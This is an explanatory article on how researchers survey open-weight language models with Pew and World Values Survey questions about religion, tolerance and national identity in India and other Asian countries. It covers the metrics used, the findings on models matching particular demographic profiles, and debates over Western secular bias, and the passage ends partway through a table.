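# The opinions of open-weight language models on religion and identity outside the West

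## How a language model is surveyed on religion and identity

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word (a "token") that might come next in a text, and a chatbot builds its replies from those predictions, one token at a time. Polling organisations have spent decades writing questions that sort people by what they believe. In the early 2020s, researchers began giving poll questions to models, recording which answers the models made probable, and asking which people, if any, those answers resembled.

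Much of the early work compared models' answers with those of Americans. More recent studies look at India, East Asia and Southeast Asia, particularly at questions about religion, such as how much respect other faiths deserve, who counts as a true member of the nation, and whether people should marry outside their community. A country's majority and its minorities can differ sharply on these questions, so it matters whose answers a model reproduces.

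### Open-weight models and their "opinions"

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Researchers usually survey Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral. ChatGPT and Claude run on servers that their owners control, and *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) points out that the owners can update the models without announcing it. A downloaded model stays the same, and the researcher can read every probability it computes. The work is also cheap, since Shankar, S P and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes the Model doth preach*, ran ten open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on a single laptop. By late 2026, models of that size and age are far behind the best open-weight ones, so results from them may not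 hold for language models in general.

Developers often publish two versions of the same model. They train the base model only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on a form. They train the instruction-tuned version further, on examples of instructions with suitable responses and sometimes on people's ratings of competing answers. The difference matters for a survey because the views of the people who wrote the examples or rated the answers can affect the model's answers in ways that the original internet text did not.

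Researchers measure a model opinion distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model gives to the answer options of a survey question. This does not require the model to believe anything. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use "LM opinions" for brevity, but they do not take models to have opinions of their own, only to reflect those of the humans involved in making them. "Llama considers religious tolerance very important" means that the token for that option had the highest probability after this question, in this format. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same leaning would appear in an ordinary conversation.

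### From a poll question to a set of probabilities

The later Asian studies adapt a procedure that Santurkar and colleagues developed for the United States. The researcher turns a multiple-choice question from a published survey into a text prompt, keeping the options in their original order and putting a letter before each. The prompt ends where the answer letter should come next. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, and the researcher records those for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and ignores the rest.

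Suppose the model gives the four answer letters probabilities of 0.30, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.03. These add up to 0.60 because the rest went to other tokens. Dividing each by 0.60 gives 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05, which is the model opinion distribution for the question. Santurkar and colleagues leave any "refused" option out of this step and compare refusals separately. For the human respondents, the researcher adds up the answers, using the weight the pollster assigned to each person to correct for uneven sampling.

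Researchers can also add a sentence or two before the question telling the model to answer as a member of some group, which is known as steering by prompt. Without this instruction, they measure the model's default answers.

### One question, three measures

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, asked Indians how important respecting other religions is to their own religious identity. The four possible answers were "very", "somewhat", "not too" and "not at all" important. The example here applies that question to three imaginary models. The 80% in the first row is Pew's real figure, and every other probability is invented.

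| | Very | Somewhat | Not too | Not at all | Hamming mismatch | Representativeness | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.095 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.040 |
| Model C | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.129 |

Hamming distance is the share of questions on which two sets of answers differ. The researcher takes only the model's most probable answer to each question and compares it with one respondent's answer at a time, as Shankar and colleagues did in their 2025 search for the survey respondents closest to each model. On a single question the distance is 0 or 1. The most probable answer for models A and B is "very important", which matches 80% of people, so their average distance is 0.20. Model C's most probable answer is "somewhat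 important" by a small margin, so it disagrees with 90% of people, although it differs from model A by only 0.06 in probability.

The representativeness score takes the order of the options into account. It starts from the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it travels. With N options,

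R = 1 − W / (N − 1).

Turning the people's answers into model A's means moving 0.30 of them one step, from "very" to "somewhat", so W is 0.30 and R is 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90. For model B, 0.15 must move three steps, from "very" to "not at all", so W is 0.45 and R is 0.85. For model C, 0.36 must move one step, so W is 0.36 and R is 0.88. The score for a whole survey is the average across its questions.

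Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the order. It compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If p stands for the people's probabilities, q for the model's and m for their average,

JSD = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m),

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. For model A the midpoint is 0.65, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.05. The people's sum comes to 0.107, the model's to 0.082, and half of each gives 0.095. Model B gets 0.040, less than half as much, because less probability has changed places and the formula takes no notice of how far it went.

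From best to worst, the representativeness score ranks the models A, C, B, and the divergence ranks them B, A, C. The Hamming mismatch is the same for A and B. Which ranking to trust depends on which errors matter to the reader. Model B gives "not at all important" four times the weight that people do. Anyone concerned about hostility between faiths would probably call it the worst of the three, and only the representativeness score ranks it last.

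That score has its own weakness, because it can make a poor match look good. A model that spread its probability evenly over the four options would get 0.62 here. One that put all its probability on "very important" would get 0.88 and beat model B, even though a fifth of the population gave other answers.

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) reports both representativeness (R) and Jensen-Shannon values for Asian countries. For the smallest Llama 3.2 model in Taiwan, it lists an R of 0.95 and a Jensen-Shannon value of 0.88 for English prompts. No set of four-option questions could produce both. With a divergence that large, more than three-quarters of the probability has to move at least one step, so R cannot be much above 0.7. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers describe different questions, since the paper gives scores above 0.91 for non-religious items and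 makes the Jensen-Shannon comparison on religious ones. It also switches between "divergence" and "distance". The usual Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.25 is a distance of 0.5.

### The American beginnings

Santurkar and colleagues built their test, OpinionQA, from 1,498 questions in 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. They gave it to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, none of them open-weight, and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Every group's answers were closer to those of the American public as a whole than any model's were. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans agree on climate change.

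They also found that later training changed the answers. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, moderate politics and a Protestant or Catholic affiliation. The answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, educated and well-off people, and of people who were not religious or belonged to religions other than Buddhism, Islam and Hinduism. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 for closeness to conservatives and 0.774 for closeness to liberals, while its tuned successor text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721. Tuning opened a gap of only about 0.04 between the two groups and lowered both scores by more than that. The scores fell partly because text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people disagree among themselves.

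OpinionQA is in English and covers only the United States, and Santurkar and colleagues called for equivalents for other countries. They also wanted developers to use the scores to examine models rather than as a target, because a model that matched public opinion perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

### The cultural map

Another method compares models with whole countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew a chart that places societies on two axes, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the first axis as the importance of religious doctrine in a society and the second as people's freedom from kinship obligations in planning their lives. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), each country's position comes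 from ten indicators: happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and of abortion, national pride, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy. A factor analysis reduces these to two scores per person, and a weighted average of those scores gives the country's point. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked models the same ten questions in ten slightly different wordings, placed the answers on the map by the same calculation, and measured the straight-line distance to each country. The method is coarse for studying opinions on religion and identity, because only one of the ten questions mentions God and none asks about other faiths. Its results are also unstable. Nguyen and Ahmad moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, a gap comparable to that between actual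 countries, just by changing the tone of the prompt. The World Values Survey also attaches a judgement to the map, describing the drift towards its secular, self-expressive corner as "emancipatory moral progression".

### The three Pew surveys of Asia

Researchers have used three Pew surveys in Asia to study more detailed questions about religion and differences within a country. The largest, which Sahgal, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe in *Religion in India*, consisted of 29,999 face-to-face interviews with adults in India between November 2019 and March 2020. Pew drew clusters of districts at random, then subdistricts, then villages or urban census blocks, then twelve households in each and one adult per household. The response rate was 86%. Interviewers could not work in the Kashmir Valley, Manipur or Sikkim, and Pew moved the 480 interviews meant for the Kashmir Valley to other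 Muslim-majority areas.

A simple random sample would have included few members of the smaller religions, so Pew gave areas with many minority residents a higher chance of selection. For example, Mansahi and Sameli, two subdistricts of Bihar, each have about 84,000 people, but Mansahi was more likely to be selected because it is 44% Muslim and Sameli is 9%. Weighting then reduces the influence of such areas on the results to correct for their higher chance of selection.

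| Religion | Share in 2011 census | Interviews | Share of interviews | Share after weighting | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 81.0% | 22,975 | 76.6% | 81.7% | ±3.0 |
| Muslim | 12.9% | 3,336 | 11.1% | 11.2% | ±5.2 |
| Sikh | 1.9% | 1,782 | 5.9% | 2.3% | ±7.6 |
| Christian | 2.4% | 1,011 | 3.4% | 2.6% | ±5.9 |
| Buddhist | 0.7% | 719 | 2.4% | 1.7% | ±8.8 |
| Jain | 0.4% | 109 | 0.4% | 0.2% | ±11.9 |

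Another 67 respondents had a different religion or none. Pew had aimed for at least 5,000 Muslims but fell well short. Its weights match the sample to the census on age, gender, education, region and urban or rural residence, but not directly on religion, so Muslims remain somewhat under-represented after weighting. A study that ignores the weights has more than twice as many Sikhs in its sample as it should. Sampling error could explain a ten-point gap between a model's answer and the Jain answer.

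The other two surveys cover eleven places, with far fewer respondents in each. Pew Research Center's *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* draws on interviews with 10,390 adults in Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam between June and September 2023. Interviewers called randomly generated phone numbers except in Vietnam, where they visited households and could not reach an estimated 11% of the population. Pew's *Buddhism, Islam and Religious Pluralism in South and Southeast Asia* draws on interviews with 13,122 adults between June and September 2022, by mobile phone in Malaysia and Singapore and in person in Cambodia, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Pew sampled southern Thailand more heavily to reach enough Muslims and corrected for this afterwards. In both surveys, Pew weighted the answers to account for each person's chance of selection where the design required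 it, then adjusted the weights to match official figures on age, gender, education and region.

The religious settings differ widely. Religion News Service's *With world’s highest rates of religiously unaffiliated, East Asia remains spiritually vibrant* (2024) reports that the share of adults in East Asia with "no religion" ranges from 27% in Taiwan to 61% in Hong Kong. Pew Research Center's *South and Southeast Asia Survey Dataset* shows that nearly all Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia connect their religion with truly belonging to the nation.

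Differences in language and timing affect every comparison between people and models that uses this material. Pew's interviewers in India worked in 17 languages and used English in only 246 of the 29,999 interviews, while Shankar and colleagues gave the models the English questionnaire in 2025 and added translations only in the later study. Views in India have also changed over time. The share of Indians who think belief in God is necessary for morality rose from 70% in 2013 to 79% in 2019 and 85% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *In the U.S. and other countries, fewer people now say it’s necessary*. A model that disagrees with Indians' views in early 2020 may, on some questions, be closer to their views today, or further from them.

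### What Indians told Pew

In Pew Research Center's *Key findings about religion in India*, 84% of Indian adults say respecting all religions is very important to being "truly Indian", and 80% say respecting other religions is a very important part of their own. But many also oppose interfaith marriage. Among Hindus, 67% say it is very important to stop Hindu women from marrying outside the religion, and 65% say the same of Hindu men. Among Muslims, 80% say this of Muslim women and 76% of Muslim men.

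Sahgal and colleagues found that 45% of Hindus would accept neighbours of any of the other main religions, while 45% would turn away at least one group. They also found that 36% of Hindus would not want a Muslim neighbour. Among Jains, 54% would refuse a Muslim neighbour, while 92% would accept a Hindu.

In India, the people who praise religious tolerance are mostly the same people who oppose mixed marriage. Among Hindus who think it very important to stop Hindu women from marrying outside the religion, 82% also consider respect for other religions very important to being Hindu, compared with 85% of those with no such concern about marriage. The title of Pew's full report, *Tolerance and Segregation*, reflects this combination. A single scale of "tolerance" therefore fits these answers poorly. If a model gave the warmest available answer to every question, its answers would match those of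 most Indians on respect but differ from them on marriage, and an average over the survey would hide both facts.

Among Hindus in India, 64% think that being Hindu is very important to being truly Indian, and 59% think the same of speaking Hindi. Hindu voters who hold both views and backed the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party in 2019 are more likely than other Hindu voters to want to prevent marriages out of the faith (83% against 61%), but they are also more likely to believe that religious diversity benefits the country (65% against 47%). Region matters as much as party. In central India, 83% of Hindus think being Hindu is very important to being truly Indian, compared with 42% in the south, so the national figure of 64% describes neither region well.

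## The view that models hold one profile per country and sideline minorities

Indians disagree by region and religion about who is truly Indian, so any one set of answers to Pew's questions will be closer to some Indians' views than to others'. In 2025, Shankar and colleagues looked for the people whose answers most closely matched those of ten open-weight models, in India and eleven other Asian countries and territories. In each place, most of the models resembled the same kind of respondent. They took this as a sign that models could promote a "hegemonic worldview", the outlook of a dominant group presented as if it were everyone's, and undermine minority perspectives.

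The worry is that the models of Meta, Google and Mistral all answer questions about faith and marriage as the same sort of person would. Someone from a smaller community would then gain nothing by switching between them, and might never learn that the answer depends on who is asked.

### Finding the nearest respondents

The ten models were five base models and their instruction-tuned versions: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion), two releases of Mistral 7B (7 billion each), and Gemma 2 (9 billion).

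A small change of wording can change a model's answer, so Shankar and colleagues used a paraphrasing program called Parrot to produce several versions of each question. They also repeated the test with five random seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices. They took the model's most probable answer each time and kept the most frequent one, which left one answer per question, as if the model had filled in the questionnaire once.

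They then computed the Hamming distance between the model's questionnaire and every respondent's. For India they kept the 1,000 nearest respondents, about 3% of the sample. For each of the other places they kept the nearest 100, about 5% of an average national sample. The closest-respondent profile is the most common value of each trait, such as age band or religion, among these people.

Because the method takes each trait separately, the profile may not match any real person. If 60% of the nearest respondents were men, 60% were Hindu and 60% lived in the north, the profile would be a Hindu man from the north, even if none of them was all three. The profile also doesn't show the size of each majority. It would be northern whether 51% or 95% of a model's nearest respondents lived in the north.

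Shankar and colleagues point out another weakness themselves. The method treats all questions as equally relevant, so a question about a religious practice counts as much as one about whether to accept a Muslim neighbour.

### Who the nearest respondents were

In India, the profile was a Hindu man of the General caste, aged 35 to 44, married or living with a partner, with a high-school education and a home in the rural north. The General castes are those outside the official categories of disadvantaged groups. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) puts the Scheduled Castes at 25% of Indians, the Scheduled Tribes at 9% and the Other Backward Classes at 35%, which leaves about three in ten for the General castes. The profile therefore combines the religion of a large majority with the caste status of a minority that has traditionally been better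 off.

The table gives the profiles for the other places, next to the religious make-up that Pew Research Center reports for each. The nearest respondents in most places were mainly married men, so the table mentions sex only for the exceptions.

| Place | Religion in the profile | Religious make-up of adults | Other common traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Buddhist | 46% Buddhist, 42% no religion | Aged 45–59, university-educated |
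| Hong Kong | Buddhist | 61% no religion, 20% Christian, 14% Buddhist | At least upper secondary schooling |
| South Korea | Buddhist | 52% no religion, about a third Christian, 14% Buddhist | Over 60, in or around Seoul |
| Taiwan | Buddhist | 28% Buddhist, 27% no religion, 24% Daoist | Aged 45–59, bachelor's degree, New Taipei City, men and women equally |
| Vietnam | Buddhist | 48% no religion, 38% Buddhist, 10% Christian | Woman aged 35–44, bachelor's degree, central Vietnam |
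| Indonesia | Muslim | Muslim majority | Aged 35–44, high school, Java |
| Malaysia | Muslim | Muslim majority | Upper secondary schooling or more |
| Cambodia | Buddhist | At least 70% Buddhist | Rural, primary school up to grade 5 |
| Singapore | Buddhist, then Hindu | 31% Buddhist, 20% no religion, 19% Christian, 15% Muslim | Bachelor's degree |
| Sri Lanka | Buddhist | At least 70% Buddhist | Rural, senior secondary schooling, neither sex clearly ahead |
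| Thailand | Not given | At least 70% Buddhist | Aged 45–59, upper secondary schooling |

The most striking cases are South Korea and Hong Kong, where most adults have no religion and Christians outnumber Buddhists, but the models' nearest respondents were mostly Buddhists. Singapore shows a smaller mismatch. Hindus came second among the nearest respondents there, although they are only part of the 15% of Singaporeans outside the four largest groups. Population make-up alone cannot explain results like these, so they are the best evidence that something in the models favours one kind of respondent.

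These results fit badly with the claim that models sideline minorities. In South Korea the profile belongs to a religious minority of 14%, and it leaves out the views of the non-religious half of the country and the Christian third. The data can support the claim that models match one kind of respondent best in each place, but that respondent is not always from the majority. In several places with an obvious majority, such as India and Indonesia, the profile could reflect how many such people were in the sample. Shankar and colleagues give this explanation for one trait, attributing the female profile in Vietnam to the larger number of women among the respondents there.

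Some models departed from the common profile. In India, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Gemma 2 Instruct were closer to people in the west of the country than in the north, and the Llama model was also closer to people with only a primary education. In Thailand, the same two models were closer to people with a primary education. In Hong Kong, Llama 3.2 Instruct and the base version of Llama 3.1 were closer to people with an undergraduate education. These exceptions usually differed from the common profile in no more than two traits.

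The income of the Indian profile is unclear. Shankar and colleagues report in their text that most of the nearest Indian respondents lived in households earning more than 10,000 rupees a month, then about $140, but they describe the profile as low-income in the caption to the chart that compares the models. Both could be true if most of these households earned only slightly more than 10,000 rupees, but the category also includes well-off families, so income is best left out of the profile. They also list two children as typical of the profiles across most of East Asia, and no children for Taiwan.

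The paper includes a warning about the profiles that is easy to miss next to the language of the abstract. According to the paper, the profiles serve only to show how similar the models are to one another, inherit any sampling biases in the surveys, and hold only for those surveys. It also asks readers not to use them to stereotype any group. On this reading, the Indian result means that ten models' answers matched roughly the same profile within one set of respondents, not that Llama has the opinions of a Hindu farmer in Uttar Pradesh.

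### Why training on instructions made little difference

Base models and their instruction-tuned versions had much the same profiles. This is surprising because Santurkar and colleagues had found that OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal and well-off Americans than its base models were. Shankar and colleagues argue that the results differ because OpenAI had used people's ratings of answers, whereas instruction tuning only teaches a model to imitate written examples.

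That explanation does not work for the Llama models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2025) reviews developers' own accounts of their training and describes the fine-tuning of Llama 3 as many rounds of reinforcement learning with human feedback, which is training on people's ratings. A likelier reason is that the profile is too coarse to register the change. Santurkar and colleagues found, among other things, that a tuned model put nearly all its probability on a single option, which Hamming distance cannot detect.

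### Asking a model to answer as someone else

A default profile would matter less if users could easily get a different one. Shankar and colleagues tested this on the Indian survey with the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2. They prepared three copies of each question, some paraphrased, and gave each copy a different instruction to answer as a member of a particular religion. They combined the three answers into one, as before, and calculated the average Hamming distance between the model's answers and those of each religion's respondents. Then they compared these averages with those obtained without any instruction.

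The averages hardly moved, whichever religion Shankar and colleagues asked for and whichever version they used. They also read the explanations the models generated for their choices. When the instruction was to answer as a Muslim, the explanations contained Arabic greetings and honorifics, but the opinions were mostly the same as before. If this holds generally, a user who asks for a Muslim's answer would get one that sounds like a Muslim's but has the content of the default.

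However, the test could have missed a real change. Most Hindus and most Muslims in India give the same answer about women marrying outside their religion, so a model that imitated each group perfectly would give the same answer for both. Even where the groups differ, an average over the whole survey would barely show a change in the model's answers. Suppose a survey has 100 questions with two options each. Hindus and Muslims answer 90 of them alike, and on each of the other ten, 70% of Muslims and 30% of Hindus choose the first option. A model that switched from the most common Hindu answer to the most common Muslim answer on all ten would go from disagreeing with 70% of Muslims on those questions to disagreeing with 30%. Its average distance to Muslims would fall by 0.4 on those ten questions, but by only 0.04 over the whole survey.

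A fairer test would use only the questions on which the most common Hindu and Muslim answers differ. It should also include larger models. Llama 3.2 was the smallest in the study, and Shankar and colleagues reported in 2026 that a prompt beginning "You are a citizen of ..." did bring the answers of two commercial models closer to those of the target population.

### From similar profiles to a hegemonic worldview

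The argument about a hegemonic worldview has four premises. Developers train their models on overlapping data in which some groups hardly appear. As a result, models from different companies resemble the same kind of person. Users cannot get a different point of view by asking for one. The text models produce goes back onto the internet, where it becomes training data for later models and strengthens the original leaning. Shankar and colleagues present this outcome as a risk but did not measure any effect on the internet or on later models.

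There is good evidence that training data overlap, at least for older models. Vu and colleagues compared the documented sources of early language models and found that many were the same, including Wikipedia, collections of books, and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Meta listed such sources for the first Llama. For Llama 3, the generation that Shankar and colleagues tested, it disclosed only "a variety of data sources" with knowledge up to the end of 2023. The models in their study probably share training data too, but nobody outside the companies can check.

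It is less clear that the training data explain these particular profiles. Shankar and colleagues argue that online text over-represents the privileged part of society that has internet access. If so, the nearest Indian respondent should be an urban graduate, but the profile is a rural man with a high-school education. In Cambodia it is a villager who did not finish primary school. Such people write very little of the text online. The explanation better fits the graduates in the profiles for Vietnam and Taiwan, and perhaps the concentration on Java in Indonesia. Shankar and colleagues attribute that concentration to the amount of online text from Java, but more than half of Indonesians live there anyway. Because the explanation fits only some countries, the test itself may have produced part of the pattern, for instance through the make-up of the samples or a model's preference for certain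 answer letters.

### Stories about Indian weddings

Seth and colleagues found a similar imbalance in stories rather than multiple-choice answers. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, for 500-word stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Some prompts simply asked for a story, while others showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. Half of the prompts also asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. They collected 100 stories for each combination, 7,200 in all, coded them by hand for religion or caste, and compared the results with official population figures instead of survey responses.

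When the prompt was a plain request, Hindus appeared more often than their share of the population in every state and for every ritual. The General castes were also over-represented. In stories about births, they exceeded their population share by 54 percentage points in Uttar Pradesh and 34 in Odisha. In stories about deaths, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

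Asking for a different story changed the mix of castes, sometimes so much that the General castes became under-represented, as in Rajasthan. It had little effect on the mix of religions except in Odisha, where more stories featured tribal communities, usually without naming the tribe. Muslims remained almost absent. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that a user can get a story about a Muslim wedding by asking for one, but they are concerned with what appears without such a request.

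They suggest that models have a "winner-take-all" quality. Suppose that 80% of the wedding stories in the training data are about Hindus. A program that always chose the most likely kind of story would write about Hindus every time. More varied data would not help much, because the program would still write only about the largest group. This is the most serious version of the worry about minorities, since it would turn a modest majority in the data into a near-monopoly in the output.

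It remains a conjecture, because Seth and colleagues could not inspect the training data. Language models normally pick continuations at random, in proportion to their probabilities. A model that did this faithfully would write about Hindus 80% of the time, so something must have concentrated the probabilities further. The later stages of training are an obvious candidate, given what Santurkar and colleagues found about OpenAI's tuned models, but the story experiment cannot confirm this.

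One of the results in the same study goes against the idea that the model simply adopts the majority's outlook. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about marriages between castes far more often than they occur in India, and often with themes of respect and acceptance. Seth and colleagues think that it may pick the caste of each partner independently. If p is the share of each caste group, the rate of mixed couples would then be

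Σ p(1 − p).

With three groups of 30%, 45% and 25%, for example, this comes to 0.21 + 0.2475 + 0.1875, or about 65% of couples. Real families rarely choose spouses that way. So a model can fill its stories with upper-caste Hindus and still portray their marriages in ways that many upper-caste Hindus would not recognise. Shankar and colleagues' argument is about whose opinions a model's text expresses, which is a separate question from who appears in it.

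### AI text as training data

The amount of AI text on the internet has grown a great deal since Shankar and colleagues wrote. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of their detection programs. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Developers who train models on web pages will therefore collect a lot of text from earlier models.

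Much of this text has nothing to do with religion or national identity. Nearly four-fifths of the increase came from the least connected sites on the web, including those of a French roofing contractor and a dog-walking service in Louisville. On the most central sites, such as those of large platforms and international institutions, the share was 11.6%. The estimate also counts pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, which may still express the person's own views.

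In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested whether repeated training on model-written text strengthens a leaning, in this case stereotypes about gender and work. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies. They then had it write biographies, trained it on those, and repeated the cycle five times. In the version where the model completed the openings of real biographies, a measure of how unequally it recognised the professions of men and women rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 42%. After five rounds, the inequality measure had reached 19.4 and the knowledge score had dropped to 32%. A developer who watched only the usual quality scores would have missed the early rise in bias.

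The increase was not steady in every version. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the same measure rose to 18.8 after two rounds, then fell to 13.5 after five, close to its starting value. By then the knowledge score was 25%, about what guessing would score on a four-option test. The experiment is harsher than real training because each round used only newly generated biographies. Vu and colleagues conclude from developers' accounts that companies usually keep much of their older data and add to it. Other researchers have found that keeping human-written text in the mix limits the damage.

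Vu and colleagues studied what happens when models train on one another's output as well as their own. In their experiments, this made the models more alike on shared tasks, as Shankar and colleagues fear, but it also exposed them to material missing from their own training data. On religion, the outcome would depend on whether any widely used model produced a substantial amount of text from minority points of view. No one has run a comparable experiment on religious opinions.

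Shankar and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. The other is synthetic data, which is text that a program writes to make a training set more diverse. Synthetic text could help if it were planned carefully, but the wedding stories show a risk. Seth and colleagues searched official records and the web and could not find 18.2% of the caste names that GPT-4 Turbo produced for Odisha across the three rituals. Odisha was also the state where requests for variety brought in the most tribal stories.

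### One worldview or twelve

Even if all four premises hold, they do not imply a single global worldview, because the profiles differ by country. The same models' opinions resemble those of Hindus in India, Muslims in Indonesia and Buddhists in Sri Lanka. Shankar and colleagues describe the opinions they recorded as largely appropriate to each place.

There are two ways to interpret this. The models may adapt to the country, since many of Pew's questions name it, and answer roughly as a prominent local group would. Their answers would then have a dozen local leanings, each of which could be a problem for the people it leaves out, but Indonesian Muslims and Indian Hindus would not be getting the same outlook. Alternatively, the models may give much the same answers everywhere, perhaps warm towards religion and polite about other people's, and match whichever people in each country happen to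 answer that way. That would be one worldview, but the label "Hindu" or "Buddhist" would tell us little about it. Shankar and colleagues mention that people in surveys tend to hide attitudes they think others disapprove of, which gives some support to the second interpretation, because a model with bland, courteous answers would be closest to the respondents who were most careful with the interviewer.

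The models' answers could separate these possibilities, but the profiles cannot, because they record only which respondents were nearest. Pew asked people in India, Sri Lanka and Indonesia very similar questions about neighbours of other faiths and about whether one must belong to the main religion to be a true member of the nation. If a model's answers to those questions stayed the same when only the name of the country changed, the case for a single worldview would be much stronger.

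## The view that models carry a Western secular outlook

Many researchers think that language models lean towards the values of rich Western countries, regardless of who is asking. These values include personal choice over duty to family, tolerance in sexual matters, and religion as a private affair. They fall in the secular, self-expressive corner of the cultural map. Psychologists call the societies near that corner WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). The usual explanation is that developers train models mostly on English text and then refine them with ratings from Western, often American, workers. If that is right, Hindus and Muslims in India have much the same complaint, because the models' outlook comes from neither community.

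### One model against the world's opinions

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) was an early test from the AI company Anthropic. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers put the questions to one of Anthropic's models, which was not open-weight, and compared the probabilities it gave each answer with the average answers in each country. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over the questions.

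The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Durmus and colleagues think this is probably because most of the training text was English and most of the human ratings came from North Americans. They also varied the amount of training on ratings and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. This result differs from what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's models and suggests that, at least for this model, the original training text may matter more than the raters.

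The model's answers could be closer to Americans' than to anyone else's and still differ greatly from them. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose "a strong economy", but the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. About 31% of both Americans and Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and put most of its probability on "depends on the situation". On this question, its default was about as far from the views of religious conservatives in the United States as from those of religious conservatives in Russia.

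Durmus and colleagues then asked how someone from Russia would answer. The probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, while "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose, got 0.5%. The model's written explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. Across the whole survey, naming a country made the model's answers most similar to that country's. A better average score can therefore hide a stereotype, in this case that Russians are much more devout and uniform than they are.

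### Western or secular

"Western" and "secular" describe different things, though they often appear together in this debate. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives national averages on the World Values Survey's 1-to-10 scale for the importance of God. The average is 6.7 in the United States, 6.4 in Slovakia and 2.8 in China. About 39% of American respondents chose 10, and 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1.

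A model that treated God as unimportant would therefore be closer to the Chinese public than to the American one. GlobalOpinionQA cannot show whether the Anthropic model treated God as unimportant, because its average mixes religion with politics, media and technology. An average lean towards American opinion is evidence that a model's outlook is Western, but it provides very little evidence about whether that outlook is secular.

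### Leaving religion out

The most direct evidence on secularity comes from the AllFaith benchmark, created by a consortium of four American religious universities: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish). In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (May 2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues reported how often models mention religion when a user asks an everyday ethical or personal question, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" or "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" They did not ask models for opinions about religion.

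The researchers started with 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT. Software picked out about 1.2 million possible questions, two language models narrowed these to about 1,100, and the researchers chose 205 by hand. They added 138 from the universities and other religious organisations and kept 150 of the resulting 343 for the benchmark.

Each of 27 models answered each question once, with no special instructions. The model Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 0 to 4 for religious content, and Wingate and colleagues then counted any answer graded 1 or higher as having religious content. A passing mention of a religion, a religious leader, or a practice such as prayer or meditation was enough. Even so, only 8.4% of answers counted on average. Most models scored close to 10%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored well above the others.

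For comparison, 1,125 American adults each rated ten of the 343 questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The first three rows of the table below come from Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith*, and the last comes from Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026).

| Topic | Americans who expected religion | Model answers that mentioned it |
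|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
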